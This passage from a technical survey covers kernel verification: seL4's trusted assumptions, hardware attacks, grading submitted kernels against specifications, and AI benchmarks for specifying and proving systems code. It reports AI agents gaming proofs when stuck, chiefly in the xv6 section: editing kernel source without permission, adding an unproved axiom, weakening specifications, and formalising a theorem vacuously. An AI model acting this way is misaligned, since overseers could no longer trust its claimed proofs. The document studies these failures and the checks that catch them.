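| Kernel's own use of virtual memory | proved under conditions that people listed by hand | proved |
| Devices that use DMA | must be absent or well behaved | disk driver proved against a model, tested on QEMU |
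| Compiler and linker | checked for some builds, otherwise trusted | no trust needed, because the proof is about the binary |
| Tools that import the code | C parser, unless the binary check applies | the script that copies the binary into Rocq |
| Proof checker | Isabelle, plus HOL4, Z3 and Sonolar for the binary check | Rocq |
| Theorem statement | trusted, with tests of the interface | trusted, and anyone can run the kernel to see that it responds |

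The seL4 project no longer has to trust the compiler for some builds, but it still has to trust everything else that Klein and colleagues had to trust in 2009. The project also proved an earlier version of the boot code against an executable specification, but the current proofs don't cover boot code.

Other researchers have tackled the remaining assumptions. *Low-Level Program Verification under Cached Address Translation*, a thesis about reasoning with a TLB, explains that all major verified kernels had left the TLB as an assumption. Modelling it is awkward because even a memory read can then change the machine's state. The xv6 proof covers the TLB, the assembly code and the boot code, but its readers have to trust larger models.

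Isabelle helps keep the list of assumptions about seL4's C code complete. According to *Which code is verified?*, a thread on the seL4 forum, every C function in the kernel file has a proof, has an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel. The seL4 proof also assumes that virtual memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The developers justify this by proving conditions such as "the kernel's own mapping is always present", but nothing checks that they thought of every condition.

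### Hardware outside the model

In speculative execution, a processor runs instructions before it knows whether the program will reach them. If the program does not reach them, the processor discards the results, but the caches keep traces of what it read. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, recover secrets from those traces.

Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, illustrate Spectre with a bounds check:

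```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN) {
    r = a[i];
}
```

In a model without speculation, one can prove that this code affects only the parts of the cache that can hold `i`, `r` and the array. On many real processors, the load can run before the comparison finishes, so if `i` is too large, the load can bring memory from outside the array into the cache. Code that uses the loaded value as an address can then reveal it through timing.

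Meltdown is more direct because it let a user program on affected processors speculatively read kernel memory before the permission check took effect. This matters for seL4 because every address space maps the memory the kernel may use. Since version 9.0.0, seL4 has offered mitigations for both attacks on x86 as build options, but its caveats file mentions no specific protection against later attacks such as Zenbleed and Inception. The kernel holds no cryptographic keys, but one user program may still be able to extract secrets from another.

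Neither attack contradicts a seL4 theorem. The x86 kernel has no confidentiality proof, and the confidentiality proofs for Arm and RISC-V cover only the channels in their models. Murray and van Oorschot point out that an attack on a real machine cannot refute a proof about a model.

Rowhammer threatens integrity too. Repeated accesses to one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. The models assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it. A flipped bit in a page table could give a program access to another program's memory. seL4 has no specific protection against this, although a system designer can lay out physical memory so that the flips don't cross a protection boundary.

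### Failures in code the proof left out

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, it has found defects in every class of unverified code, including unverified code in verified configurations. The table lists the most serious ones from the release notes for seL4 13.0.0 (2024), 14.0.0 (2025) and 16.0.0.

| Failure | Fixed in | Affects verified configurations |
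|---|---|---|
| Cache request for an unmapped page crashes the kernel (32-bit Arm) | 16.0.0 | yes |
| One virtual machine's thread can overwrite another's register (Arm) | 16.0.0 | yes |
| Failed entry to a virtual machine lets an attacker run code in the kernel (x86) | 16.0.0 | no |
| Wrong bookkeeping for virtual processors crashes the kernel (x86) | 14.0.0 | no |
| Null pointer crashes the kernel (multicore Arm with virtual machines) | 13.0.0 | no |
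| Cache request for a read-only page crashes the kernel (64-bit Arm) | 13.0.0 | no |

The first failure shows how a crash can get past a correct proof:

1. A program maps a page table and then maps a frame through it. The frame capability records the virtual address.
2. The program unmaps the page table. The frame capability still records the old address.
3. The program asks the kernel to perform a cache operation on the frame. The kernel doesn't check that the address is still mapped, so the cache instruction causes a fault inside the kernel and the system crashes.

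The proof assumes that cache operations have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. That is true only if the kernel calls them correctly, and the proof did not require the kernel to check the address first. Every seL4 release before 16.0.0 had the bug. Systems built with seL4's standard frameworks don't give their components the capabilities needed to trigger it, but a program with untyped memory could create a thread that has them.

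The register in the second row, `PAR_EL1`, holds the result of an address translation. The kernel didn't save and restore it when it switched between threads running inside virtual machines. seL4's integrity theorem did not rule out this bug, because the proof assumes that context switching is correct.

Floating-point handling has caused subtler errors. On 64-bit Arm, the kernel could save the register that controls access to the floating-point unit twice during a switch. If another part of the kernel enabled access in between, the second save recorded a permission that the virtual machine hadn't had. On x86, the kernel could use memory after freeing it if someone deleted a virtual processor that still had active floating-point state. seL4 15.0.0 (2026) fixed a milder problem, in which a thread that enabled the unit for itself had to wait until its next turn for the change to take effect.

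In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, none in the verified protocols. Most were at the interface between verified and unverified code, for example where a program exchanges data with the operating system. The bugs that reached verified configurations of seL4 were also at the boundary of what its proof covers.

### Specifications that missed what users needed

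xv6's `kill` call takes a process number and marks that process for termination. Unused slots in the process table have the number 0, so `kill(0)` marked an empty slot, and a later process that received the slot died immediately after its creation. This violated none of the kernel's invariants, so a proof of those invariants alone would have accepted it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the bug when they tried to write down what `kill` does.

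A bug in seL4's support for virtual machines also came to light during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm, when Alison Felizzi and Ryan Barry found it independently. After the program managing a virtual machine wrote to the machine's timer registers, the kernel would sometimes put the old values back. The functional correctness proof for that architecture already existed, so the flaw must have been in the specification or in something the proof assumed.

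A correct specification can still fail to give programmers the guarantee they want. Sison points out that no one has proved that seL4's abstract specification agrees with its reference manual. For example, a program that calls `seL4_Recv` may have to wait for a signal. The wait involves the call that puts the program to sleep, any number of unrelated kernel entries, and another program's call that wakes it. The refinement proof covers each kernel entry separately, but the programmer needs a statement about the whole sequence, including that the kernel changes nothing else the program can see.

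The researchers who verified the main loop of seL4's Microkit, a framework for building systems, had to assume statements of this kind. Sison's group has nearly finished proving some of them. The group found no earlier kernel project that had attempted such a proof for calls that wait for another process.

### Errors in the proof tools

Proof checkers have bugs too. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two postmortems on soundness bugs, which can let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. In response, Lean now includes four additional kernels (in Lean, the "kernel" is the part that checks proofs), and one command rechecks a development with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

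Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, in Lean under close supervision and proved it consistent, assuming the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still affect it, so the developers translated it into Rust and proved that the Rust version refines the original algorithm. A bug would have to affect both languages' toolchains to get past both kernels.

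Adding an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, can also undermine a sound checker. During the xv6 project, an agent could not prove a property of the function that allocates inodes, because `iput` had a bug. On one attempt it changed the xv6 source code, and on another it added an axiom called `create_fresh_ty`. The source change was caught because the agent had no permission to update the official xv6 code. The build system exposed the axiom by reporting every axiom behind the final theorem.

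### The dispute over the word "verified"

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead say which properties they proved about which object. He argues that a person can check a bug report fairly easily, whereas a proof rests on definitions, models and tools that are hard to check. A mistake in any of them can invalidate a claim about every possible run. Verification used to take so much work that researchers risked their reputations on it, and peer reviewers examined the result. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so readers can no longer assume that anyone has checked whether the theorem is trivial.

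Murray and van Oorschot offer evidence that people misunderstand what seL4's proofs guarantee. In February 2018, a Google search reported more than 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's own FAQ explained why the proofs don't guarantee that. Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a person-week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

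seL4's defenders reply that the assumptions are public and that a proof tells reviewers where to look. Klein described the result in 2009 as taking 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". The project's record supports this, even though the project itself keeps the count, which covers only departures from the specification.

The reply does less to justify the word "verified". The 2026 cache bug crashed kernels that the project called verified. It violated an assumption that had been public since 2009, and manual review had missed the bug in every release. The list of assumptions has also shrunk more across the field than for seL4 itself. Keles's wording would have had no drawback here, because "the C code of this configuration meets its specification, assuming correct cache handling" was true throughout.

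### A checklist for judging a submitted proof

Someone who grades kernels has to expect submissions that exploit an assumption, intentionally or not. The theorem statement is the easiest target. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to formalise the false claim "if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the condition is never true and the false claim becomes provable. A kernel theorem that assumes an impossible starting state has the same defect.

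| Assumption | How a submission could exploit it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem statement | impossible conditions, or a promise that an idle kernel keeps | require a proof that the conditions hold for a concrete starting state; run the kernel; insert a bug and confirm that the proof fails |
| Axioms | a new axiom replaces a difficult proof | list every axiom behind the theorem and reject any that are not on a fixed list |
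| Proof checker | a soundness bug | recheck with several independent checkers |
| Imported code | the proof is about a different program | build the binary, import it with the grader's own tool, and compare it byte for byte with the one that runs |
| Unproved functions | ordinary kernel logic moves into functions that the proof assumes correct | fix the list of such functions in advance and supply their code |
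| Assembly and cache operations | the kernel calls them with arguments that cause a fault | call them with unmapped, read-only and stale addresses on a real chip |
| Boot code | the kernel depends on one emulator's starting values | start it with random memory and every register value that the architecture permits |
| TLB | the kernel omits a flush and relies on the old entry disappearing | use an emulator that keeps stale entries until a flush, and vary the TLB's size |
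| Memory ordering | the kernel omits a fence that only some chips need | run races on hardware that reorders loads and stores |
| Devices and DMA | the kernel reuses a buffer too early or relies on the order of requests | emulate a device that delays and reorders requests and accesses buffers until the last permitted moment |
| Build configuration | the proof covers one set of options and the kernel runs with another | fix the options and repeat both the build and the proof |

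Checking the axioms takes much less time than the proof itself. For xv6, it took 17 minutes of an 81-minute build. Passing the hardware tests does not show that a submission is correct, so the grader should ask for a machine-checked proof wherever one can replace a test, such as a proof that the kernel passes only mapped addresses to cache instructions.

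## Using an existing kernel specification to grade a different implementation

A grader could use an existing, tested kernel specification to judge kernels written by other people. Anyone could submit code with a proof that it meets the specification. This only works if the specification describes what a kernel must do for its users, not how the first kernel does it.

### What the grader fixes

```
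the grader fixes:         the specification and its starting state
                          the hardware model
                          the theorem
the submitter supplies:   the code
                          an abstraction relation and invariants
                          a proof of the theorem

theorem:  for every run of the hardware model with the submitted kernel,
          there is a run of the specification with the same calls,
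          the same results and the same user memory accesses
```

The grader compiles the code, loads the resulting bytes into the hardware model and runs the proof checker. It accepts the submission only if the checker confirms a proof of exactly this theorem that uses no axioms outside a fixed list.

The abstraction relation R does not appear in the theorem, so nobody has to judge whether it is sensible. A bad R only makes the proof fail. If R never holds, every step of the proof is trivial, but the proof still fails because R must hold between the starting states. If R relates every pair of states, the proof fails because it must show that the specification can give page 0 to A even when B already owns it, and the specification does not allow that.

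The theorem has to cover user memory accesses because they happen without any call to the kernel. If it compared only calls and results, a kernel could return the right page numbers, map every page into both page tables, and still satisfy the theorem. In the four-page example, the specification therefore needs another operation, access(p, i), which succeeds if s(i) = p and faults otherwise. The hardware model looks up page i in p's page table, so the proof succeeds only if the kernel has filled in the tables correctly. *Ghost in the Android Shell* (Memarian, Simner and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in Google's pKVM hypervisor with a specification that describes the address translations the hardware performs, as well as the results of calls.

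### Two allocators and three specifications

Suppose one person submits the bitmap allocator from the page example, and another submits an allocator that keeps the free pages in a linked list:

```
int next[4] = {-1, 0, 1, 2};    // the free page after each one, or -1
int head = 3;                   // the first free page, or -1

int alloc(int p) {
    int i = head;
    if (i == -1) return -1;     // error
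    head = next[i];             // take page i off the list
    map_page(p, i);
    return i;
}
```

Both submissions can use the same R, which mentions only the page tables, but their invariants differ. The list's invariant is that following `next` from `head` visits every unmapped page exactly once and no other page, and ends at −1. If `head` is page i, then i is unmapped, so by R it is free and the specification lets the kernel hand it out. If `head` is −1, every page is mapped, so the specification permits an error.

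Whether the grader accepts these submissions depends on how it specifies alloc:

| Specification of alloc | Bitmap | Linked list | `return -1;` |
|---|---|---|---|
| returns the lowest free page; error only if none is free | accepted | rejected, because the first call returns 3 | rejected |
| returns any free page; error only if none is free | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| returns any free page, or an error at any time | accepted | accepted | accepted |

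The top row requires behavior that is incidental to the bitmap code, and the bottom row accepts a useless kernel. The middle row is right for this small example, but real kernels also need memory for their own data. A kernel that takes its page tables from the same pool may have to refuse a request when one page is still free, and how often this happens depends on its design. Memarian and colleagues did not want to specify how pKVM manages its memory, so they let many calls fail with an out-of-memory error at any time. That is reasonable for a hypervisor that already runs on phones, but a grader using the same rule would have to accept `return -1;`. The grader could instead permit the error only when fewer than k pages are free, with k fixed in advance, but this would exclude kernels that need more free pages.

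Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality, so a grader meant to check isolation also has to require a proof that the submitted code itself satisfies noninterference.

### What ties a specification to its first kernel

Published kernel specifications contain many details like "the lowest free page", and some of these concern data layout. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026) presents a 519-line guide that helps language models write specifications for Hyperkernel's system calls. The guide covers formulas for page-table entries, fields that hold kernel pointers, and five extra fields that record page-table mappings. According to *OSVBench*, some constants in the Hyperkernel specifications come from the kernel's compiled code. Many of these details would have no counterpart in a kernel with different data structures.

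The interface can also exclude other implementations. A Unix kernel whose `dup` picks the lowest unused descriptor doesn't meet Hyperkernel's specification, in which the caller picks the descriptor. In seL4, callers supply the memory for kernel objects, so the size of a thread object is part of the interface. A kernel that needs larger thread objects doesn't match that interface.

The programming language matters because the refinement proof needs a formal meaning for the code. seL4's abstract specification doesn't mention C, but its refinement proof is about C code. To check a Rust kernel against that specification, someone would have to give Rust a formal meaning in Isabelle or prove refinement for the kernel's machine code. Atmosphere's specification is written in Verus, which accepts only Rust. Hyperkernel's verifier works on LLVM IR, which the Rust compiler also produces, so Hyperkernel's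 data layout is a bigger obstacle than the implementation language.

A specification may also fix the points at which other code can run. The seL4 specification treats each entry to the kernel as a single step, except at the polling points in long operations. In a kernel with fine-grained locks, two calls can overlap. *SibylFS* (Ridge, Sheets and colleagues, 2015), a specification of Unix file systems, allows for this by dividing each call into three events: the invocation, a hidden step at which the call takes effect, and the return. Events from other calls can come between these, so the specification covers both kernels that handle one call at a time and kernels that handle several at once. It would still reject a kernel whose calls take effect in several visible stages. Memarian and colleagues left out the pKVM calls that work in stages, releasing a lock and taking it again.

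### Theorems about machine code

A theorem about compiled code does not depend on the language the kernel is written in. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's xv6 theorem concerns the bytes that the build produces and the console's input and output. It would also make sense for a kernel written in Rust if one dropped the clause about xv6's internal invariants.

However, the console theorem is too weak for grading. A single program with no processes or page tables could satisfy the part about console output by reading the typed commands and printing the right answers itself. It would not have to run the unverified programs that users start with `seccomp`, because the theorem never requires any output.

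To rule out such an imitation, the theorem must cover every user program, as contextual refinement does in CertiKOS. The grader would let the submitter's kernel run arbitrary machine code in user mode and compare the results visible to that code, namely the registers after each system call and the result of each memory access. This fixes the system call numbers and argument registers, so the same compiled programs run on every submission. The submitter can still choose the language, data structures, locks and compiler.

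### Attempts so far

seL4's abstract specification has already carried over from Arm to x86 and RISC-V, but all these kernels are builds of one source tree, which a configuration file selects, according to the seL4 Foundation. They show that a specification can survive a change of page-table format. They don't show that it suits a kernel somebody else designed.

None of the following variants of seL4 comes with a proof against its specification:

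- *Trusted Hart for Mobile RISC-V Security* (2022) describes a version of seL4 that also handles interrupts from cores outside its control. Its developers left verification of the modified kernel for the future.
- celskeggs, in *searust*, describes a small project as "seL4 + rust, in theory". Its instructions end with a kernel that prints "Hello, World!".
- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *safeL4*, present a Rust microkernel with capabilities modelled on seL4's. They list a design, a prototype and performance measurements as their contributions, but no proof.

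safeL4 would need a different specification from seL4's. Using a capability in seL4 takes 379 cycles on a Raspberry Pi, 139 of which are spent switching between user and kernel mode. safeL4 avoids the switch by running the kernel and its services in one address space at the same privilege level, and its basic operations are on average 1.9 times as fast as seL4's. A capability is a Rust reference instead of a slot number, and a kernel call is an ordinary function call. Isolation between services depends on the Rust compiler, so an isolation theorem could cover only services written in safe Rust, whereas seL4's covers any machine code running in user mode.

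The verified kernel Atmosphere has its own interface and specification. The seL4 Foundation's *Tutorial* describes official support for Rust, but only for programs that run on top of seL4.

The closest precedent for the grader is OSVBench, although its purpose is to grade specifications. OSVBench inserts five kinds of bugs into Hyperkernel, such as missing bounds checks, wrong privilege checks and memory leaks. The verifier checks each altered kernel against a reference specification, then against one written by a language model. The model's answer counts as correct if the two verdicts agree for every kernel. The reference specification therefore grades many kernels without a new proof. This works because the altered kernels keep Hyperkernel's data structures, so the specification still fits them.

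### SibylFS and many file systems

A grader can also test a submission, using the specification as the oracle that decides whether observed behaviour is allowed.

SibylFS tests file systems only through the calls that ordinary programs make, so it needs no access to their code. A harness runs 21,070 short scripts and records every call and its result. The checker then goes through the record, tracking the states the specification could be in, and reports an error if a result is impossible in all of them. One script renames an empty directory to the name of a non-empty one. The specification allows either of two error codes, and the network file system SSHFS returned a third.

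Ridge and colleagues tested more than 40 combinations of operating system, file system and settings. Real systems differ so much that a single specification was not enough, so SibylFS has variants for the POSIX standard, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. On the standard Linux file systems, the checker accepted all but nine records, and most of the nine failures came from the test setup. Elsewhere it found serious bugs:

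- On OpenZFS for OS X, a program could create a directory, enter it, delete it and try to create a file there. The program then used a whole processor core, and nobody could kill it.
- posixovl, which adds Unix features to simpler file systems, lost track of links during some renames. The disk could fill up while it contained no files.
- On FreeBSD, one call returned an error but still deleted a symbolic link and put a new file in its place.

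The specification does not cover crashes or the out-of-memory error, which could occur at any time. The tests do not make calls race inside the kernel. According to MIT's *SibylFS* course notes, the project has seen little development since the paper.

### An oracle inside pKVM

Much of what matters in a hypervisor is invisible in the results of its calls, so Memarian and colleagues built their oracle into pKVM. They wrote the specification in C, the language of pKVM itself, so that its developers could read it. Take the call by which Android's kernel shares a page of memory with pKVM:

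1. When the call takes the lock on a page table, the oracle reads the table and records it as a simple map from addresses to pages and permissions.
2. The oracle records the table again just before the call releases the lock.
3. A specification function uses the first record, the arguments and the call's return code to compute what the tables and registers should contain afterwards.
4. The oracle compares this with the second record and reports any difference.

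The work uncovered five bugs. One was a missing alignment check that let a malicious Android kernel overwrite memory with zeros. Another could crash the hypervisor if Android changed its memory mappings during a page fault. Running the specification exposed only the page-fault bug. The researchers found the other four by reading the code closely enough to specify it. Random testing also found nine errors in the specification, which suggests that a grader's specification needs to be tested on real kernels before it is used to grade submissions.

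The specification took about one person-year, compared with about 30 for pKVM. With its supporting code, it is about 14,000 lines long, more than pKVM's 11,000. It is closely tied to pKVM because it records state at the points where pKVM takes its locks. When pKVM's developers gave each virtual processor its own lock, Memarian and colleagues had to divide the specification's state to match.

For a different hypervisor, the submitter would have to write the functions that translate its internal state into the specification's terms. This is risky in a test because the submitter could write functions that ignore the real state and return whatever the specification expects. Page tables are an exception because the architecture fixes their format, so the grader can write one function that reads them in every submission.

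### What a pass shows and what it costs

A solver can check some kernels without a handwritten proof, but on a machine with a million pages, even the two small allocators would face the limits that influenced the designs of Hyperkernel and Atmosphere. The bitmap code has a long loop, and the linked list's invariant follows a long chain. If the verifier stops unrolling the loop after 1,000 pages, a successful check covers only searches that end within those pages. Memarian and colleagues consider Hyperkernel's restrictions impractical for a production hypervisor like pKVM.

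| Method | What a pass shows | What the submitter supplies | Example of machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | every run that the hardware model allows meets the specification | code, relation, invariants, proof | xv6: 81 minutes on 24 cores |
| Symbolic check with a solver | every input gives an allowed result, up to any limit on loops | code, relation, invariants | NiStar: 72 minutes |
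| Test oracle outside the kernel | no test produced a forbidden result | code | SibylFS: about 4 minutes |
| Test oracle inside the kernel | no test produced a forbidden result or a forbidden change to the recorded state | code, functions that read its state | pKVM: 12 seconds for 41 written tests; up to 24 hours for random ones |

With an oracle outside the kernel, the grader does nearly all the human work once, and checking each new submission takes a few minutes of machine time. If submissions must instead come with proofs, each submitter has to find invariants for a new design and can reuse only the general parts of an earlier proof such as the one for xv6.

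A grader can use one specification for both tests and proofs. Ridge and colleagues wrote theirs in Lem, which translates to OCaml code for testing and to Isabelle and HOL4 definitions for proofs. They proved that, in an earlier version of the specification, a call that returns an error leaves the file system unchanged. In the tests, a FreeBSD call returned an error but still changed the file system.

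It makes sense to run the tests first, because they take little time and a kernel that fails one does not meet the specification on that machine. If a kernel with an accepted proof fails a test, it has done something the theorem rules out, so the mistake must be in the test or in the trusted base, for example in the hardware model or the way the grader loaded the binary.

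## What AI systems can specify, build and prove in systems code

Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on one part of kernel verification at a time, such as writing a specification, writing the code, or proving a theorem someone else has stated. In the xv6 project, agents worked on both the specifications and the proofs for a whole kernel, but its code already existed.

### Writing specifications

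OSVBench has 245 tasks, five for each of 49 Hyperkernel system calls. Each task gives a language model the C code of one call, an English description of what the call should do, the definitions of the kernel's state and five worked examples. The model must write a Python function that returns the condition for the call to succeed and the kernel's state afterwards. In 196 tasks, the C code contains inserted bugs. Translating the code would copy these bugs into the specification, so the model has to follow the description wherever the code disagrees with it.

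The original 2025 evaluation covered 12 models. The best, Doubao-1.5-pro, solved 55.10% of the tasks on its first attempt. In 2026, Chang and Li reached 96.73% (237 tasks) with Claude Opus 4.6 and their 519-line guide. The guide improved the results of all nine models they tried it on.

To write the guide, Chang and Li first ran a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, without any help. It solved 123 tasks. In 49 of the failures, the specification had a syntax error, often because Hyperkernel's Python library uses round brackets to read a field and square brackets to write one. In the other 73, the specification was wrong, for example because it left out one of the call's error checks. Chang and Li then looked through the benchmark's reference specifications for patterns that would have prevented these errors.

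The guide contains no complete solutions, but the OSVBench score measures only how well a model can specify one more system call when people have already specified the others. For a new kernel, the model would have no reference specifications to learn from, and someone would also have to choose the abstract state, which OSVBench supplies.

Models do worse when they have to choose the abstraction themselves. SysMoBench tests how well they can describe real distributed systems in TLA+, a specification language. Tolmach and Klaus report that the best models scored near 100% on syntax but only around 46% on agreement with the actual code. For Etcd, a distributed database that uses the Raft protocol, Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft. This specification passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. In a specification of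 ZooKeeper, another distributed system, a model stored received votes in a set, which keeps old votes, while the real code overwrites them.

### Proving theorems that people have stated

seL4's proofs contain about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, and each can serve as a test question. The AI system gets the statement and must write a proof that Isabelle accepts. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, describe how badly early attempts went. GPT-4 proved 20% of the theorems in Selene, a benchmark of fairly easy seL4 theorems, although nearly 40% of them need only a one-line proof. On FVEL, a harder benchmark, small models trained on seL4 proofs managed 88 of 1,077.

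Progress since then has come largely from better training and from searching for a proof step by step. In February 2026, a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, proved 51.67% of 660 theorems drawn from all ten categories of seL4 proof. Its training included explanations of why each proof step works. He and colleagues went further with a search that works as follows:

1. Isabelle displays the proof state, meaning the goals that remain. A small language model suggests several next steps.
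2. Isabelle tries each step, and a program repairs some of the steps that Isabelle rejects.
3. Two tools search the new goals for counterexamples. If they find one, the search abandons that branch, because nobody can prove a false goal.
4. The search continues from the most promising state, judged by the probabilities that the language model gave to the steps so far.
5. If the search gets stuck, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that calls automatic provers, tries to finish the proof.

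A five-step proof provides five training examples, one for each state, which helps because there are few seL4 proofs to learn from. The system proved up to 77.6% of the FVEL theorems. In a test where experts worked with the system, it reduced their proof writing by 79.8% on average.

A theorem that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling references illustrates the benefit of training on seL4. The human-written proof has three steps. He et al. gave the statement to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and both failed after about a minute of reasoning. Both models misused `wp`, the seL4 project's main proof command, and cited lemmas that don't exist.

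*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test for Rust, with 849 proof tasks from eight systems verified with Verus, including the Atmosphere kernel. The best agent completed over 80% of them. It also completed over 90% of a separate set of proofs that human experts had not yet finished, so it could not have memorised those proofs.

| Test set | AI system | Date | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
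| Selene: seL4 theorems with short proofs | GPT-4 | 2024 | 20% |
| FVEL: 1,077 seL4 theorems | trained models with 7–8 billion parameters | 2024 | 8% |
| 660 theorems from all categories of seL4 proof | trained model with 7 billion parameters | February 2026 | 51.67% |
| FVEL | trained model with step-by-step search | July 2026 | 77.6% |
| VeruSAGE: 849 Verus tasks | agents using 2025 models | December 2025 | over 80% |

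The rows use different theorems, so only the two FVEL rows are directly comparable.

These scores understate what current systems can do. The general-purpose models in the tests date from 2025 or earlier, and some had only one attempt or a minute to think. An agent can run the proof checker, read the error and try again for hours. Agents working this way proved the xv6 kernel correct at the level of machine instructions. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, more than the seL4 project contains. Although that work was pure mathematics, it shows how much more capable current systems are than the models tested.

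The same benchmarks also make verification look easier than it is. Experts have already proved every statement in them, or believe they can, and the lemmas needed are often in the library. In a new project, many of the statements are false at first, and someone has to work out which ones.

### Building systems without proofs

In *OSFOUNDRY*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build a complete operating system from about 8,000 lines of structured specification. The specification describes the state changes each module makes, what modules may assume about one another, and the locking rules. One agent writes the specification from the developer's requirements, another writes the code and tests it in an emulator, a third reviews it, and a fourth makes corrections. The system boots and passes all 70 of its functional tests. Later changes to the specification added a graphical interface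 and made some operations up to 4.41 times as fast.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on 11 recent bug fixes in Linux, where it was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5. They state that the method provides no machine-checked proofs. Seventy tests are few for an operating system, since SibylFS runs 21,070 scripts on file systems alone. The agents may also revise the specification when a test or review shows that it and the code disagree. That is sensible during development, but a grader could not allow it, because a submitter could change the specification to fit a bug.

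Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) present a tool in *FM-AGENT* for checking large programs that have no written specification. It uses a language model to write an English specification of each function, based mainly on what the calling code expects. They tested it on systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that coding agents had written.

One of the programs was a C compiler written by Claude. To save time, its function for recognising C keywords rejected any word that didn't start with one of 16 characters. It therefore rejected `nullptr`, a keyword in recent versions of C. When Ding and colleagues had a model write a specification from the function's own code, the specification repeated the mistake. A specification based on the function's callers required the function to accept every C keyword, which exposed the error.

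The language model then works through each function and predicts what is true after each small block of code. If the result doesn't match the specification, the tool tries to write an input for the whole program that triggers the bug. It reports only bugs it has triggered, and found 522 new ones in programs that their developers had already tested.

This method can show that a program is wrong but can't prove it correct. In a preliminary test, Claude predicted the output of short functions correctly in 438 of 444 cases. If its errors are independent, the chance that 100 such predictions are all correct is about one in four. The tool also handles only sequential code, which rules out most of a multicore kernel.

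### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem jointly published the largest set of proofs about existing software. It covers 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with automatically generated inputs. Smith (2026) reports the result in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. The researchers also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

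The project started from existing OSS-Fuzz tests. Each is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library, and a fuzzer runs it on as many inputs as it can. Claude instead proved that the compiled test exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of these test entry points. There are about 750,000 lines of proof for each one, nearly half as many as for the whole of xv6.

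This approach avoids most of the work of writing specifications because the same short statement, that the program exits normally, applies to every library. However, the theorem covers much less. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would satisfy it, as would a library with a serious bug in a function that the test never calls. The zlib proof from the same collaboration is stronger because it also requires the code to follow the published standard.

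The proofs also assume models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, so they do not cover the same libraries compiled for x86 or bugs in how Linux handles the program's requests. Even with these limits, they compare well with fuzzing, which can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. But it is much easier to specify that a decoder never crashes than to specify what a correct kernel does.

### What the xv6 agents did when they were stuck

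Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe several failures that a benchmark would not reveal. In one, a bug in xv6 blocked an agent's proof, so the agent changed the kernel's source code and added an axiom. In another, the crash-safety theorem stayed vacuous because it assumed a fresh disk at every reboot.

Each kind of problem shows up differently:

- **The changed source code.** Recompiling an edited kernel produces a different binary, and the theorem is about the binary. The edit therefore affects the theorem's statement and every proof that mentions an address that has moved.
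- **The axiom.** The project's build reports every axiom that the final theorem depends on, so a new one appears in the list.
- **The vacuous theorem.** Near the end of the project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all work was complete and to archive the finished design notes. They expected a yes, but the agent replied that crash safety was unfinished.

The axiom report works even if nobody suspects a problem, but it could not expose the vacuous theorem because the bad assumption was part of the theorem's statement. That problem was discovered only because someone asked. The agents' design notes did record it, but by the end they filled 238 files and 165,505 lines, far more than two people could read closely while directing the agents.

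Agents also sometimes weakened a specification to make the proof easier, or redefined a term so that a guarantee became meaningless. Early in the project, each kernel function had one file containing its specification, proof and invariants. Kaashoek and Zeldovich then put each specification and each proof in separate files, so that an agent working on a proof knew which file to leave alone. Another file links each function's proof to the proofs of the functions it calls, and the link fails if the proofs rely on different specifications.

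### Abstractions and shared data

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents effective at proving a function correct once its specification and the invariants for shared data were clear. Agents were poor at introducing abstractions, so the researchers had to supply the concepts for files, directories, address translation, kernel stacks and interrupt handling. Agents also struggled to decide which lock or function should own each piece of shared data.

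An agent that lacked the right abstraction could work for days without getting closer to a proof. When asked to show that the kernel survives any user program, one agent began listing the instructions a program might execute and the memory contents it might have. The researchers needed a single invariant that holds whatever the program does. In another case, they wanted specifications to mention which core was running, and the agent started rewriting every specification and proof in the project.

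The researchers usually responded by stopping the agent, discarding its work and starting a new agent with a more precise goal. They admit that in each case they had not fully understood the problem, and that the failed attempts helped them understand it. They sometimes asked for a proof they expected to fail, to find out where a specification was wrong. Having agents review each other's designs also worked well. The new design for the disk-block cache passed between one agent and two reviewers about ten times, and every round exposed new errors.

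### From a teaching kernel to Linux

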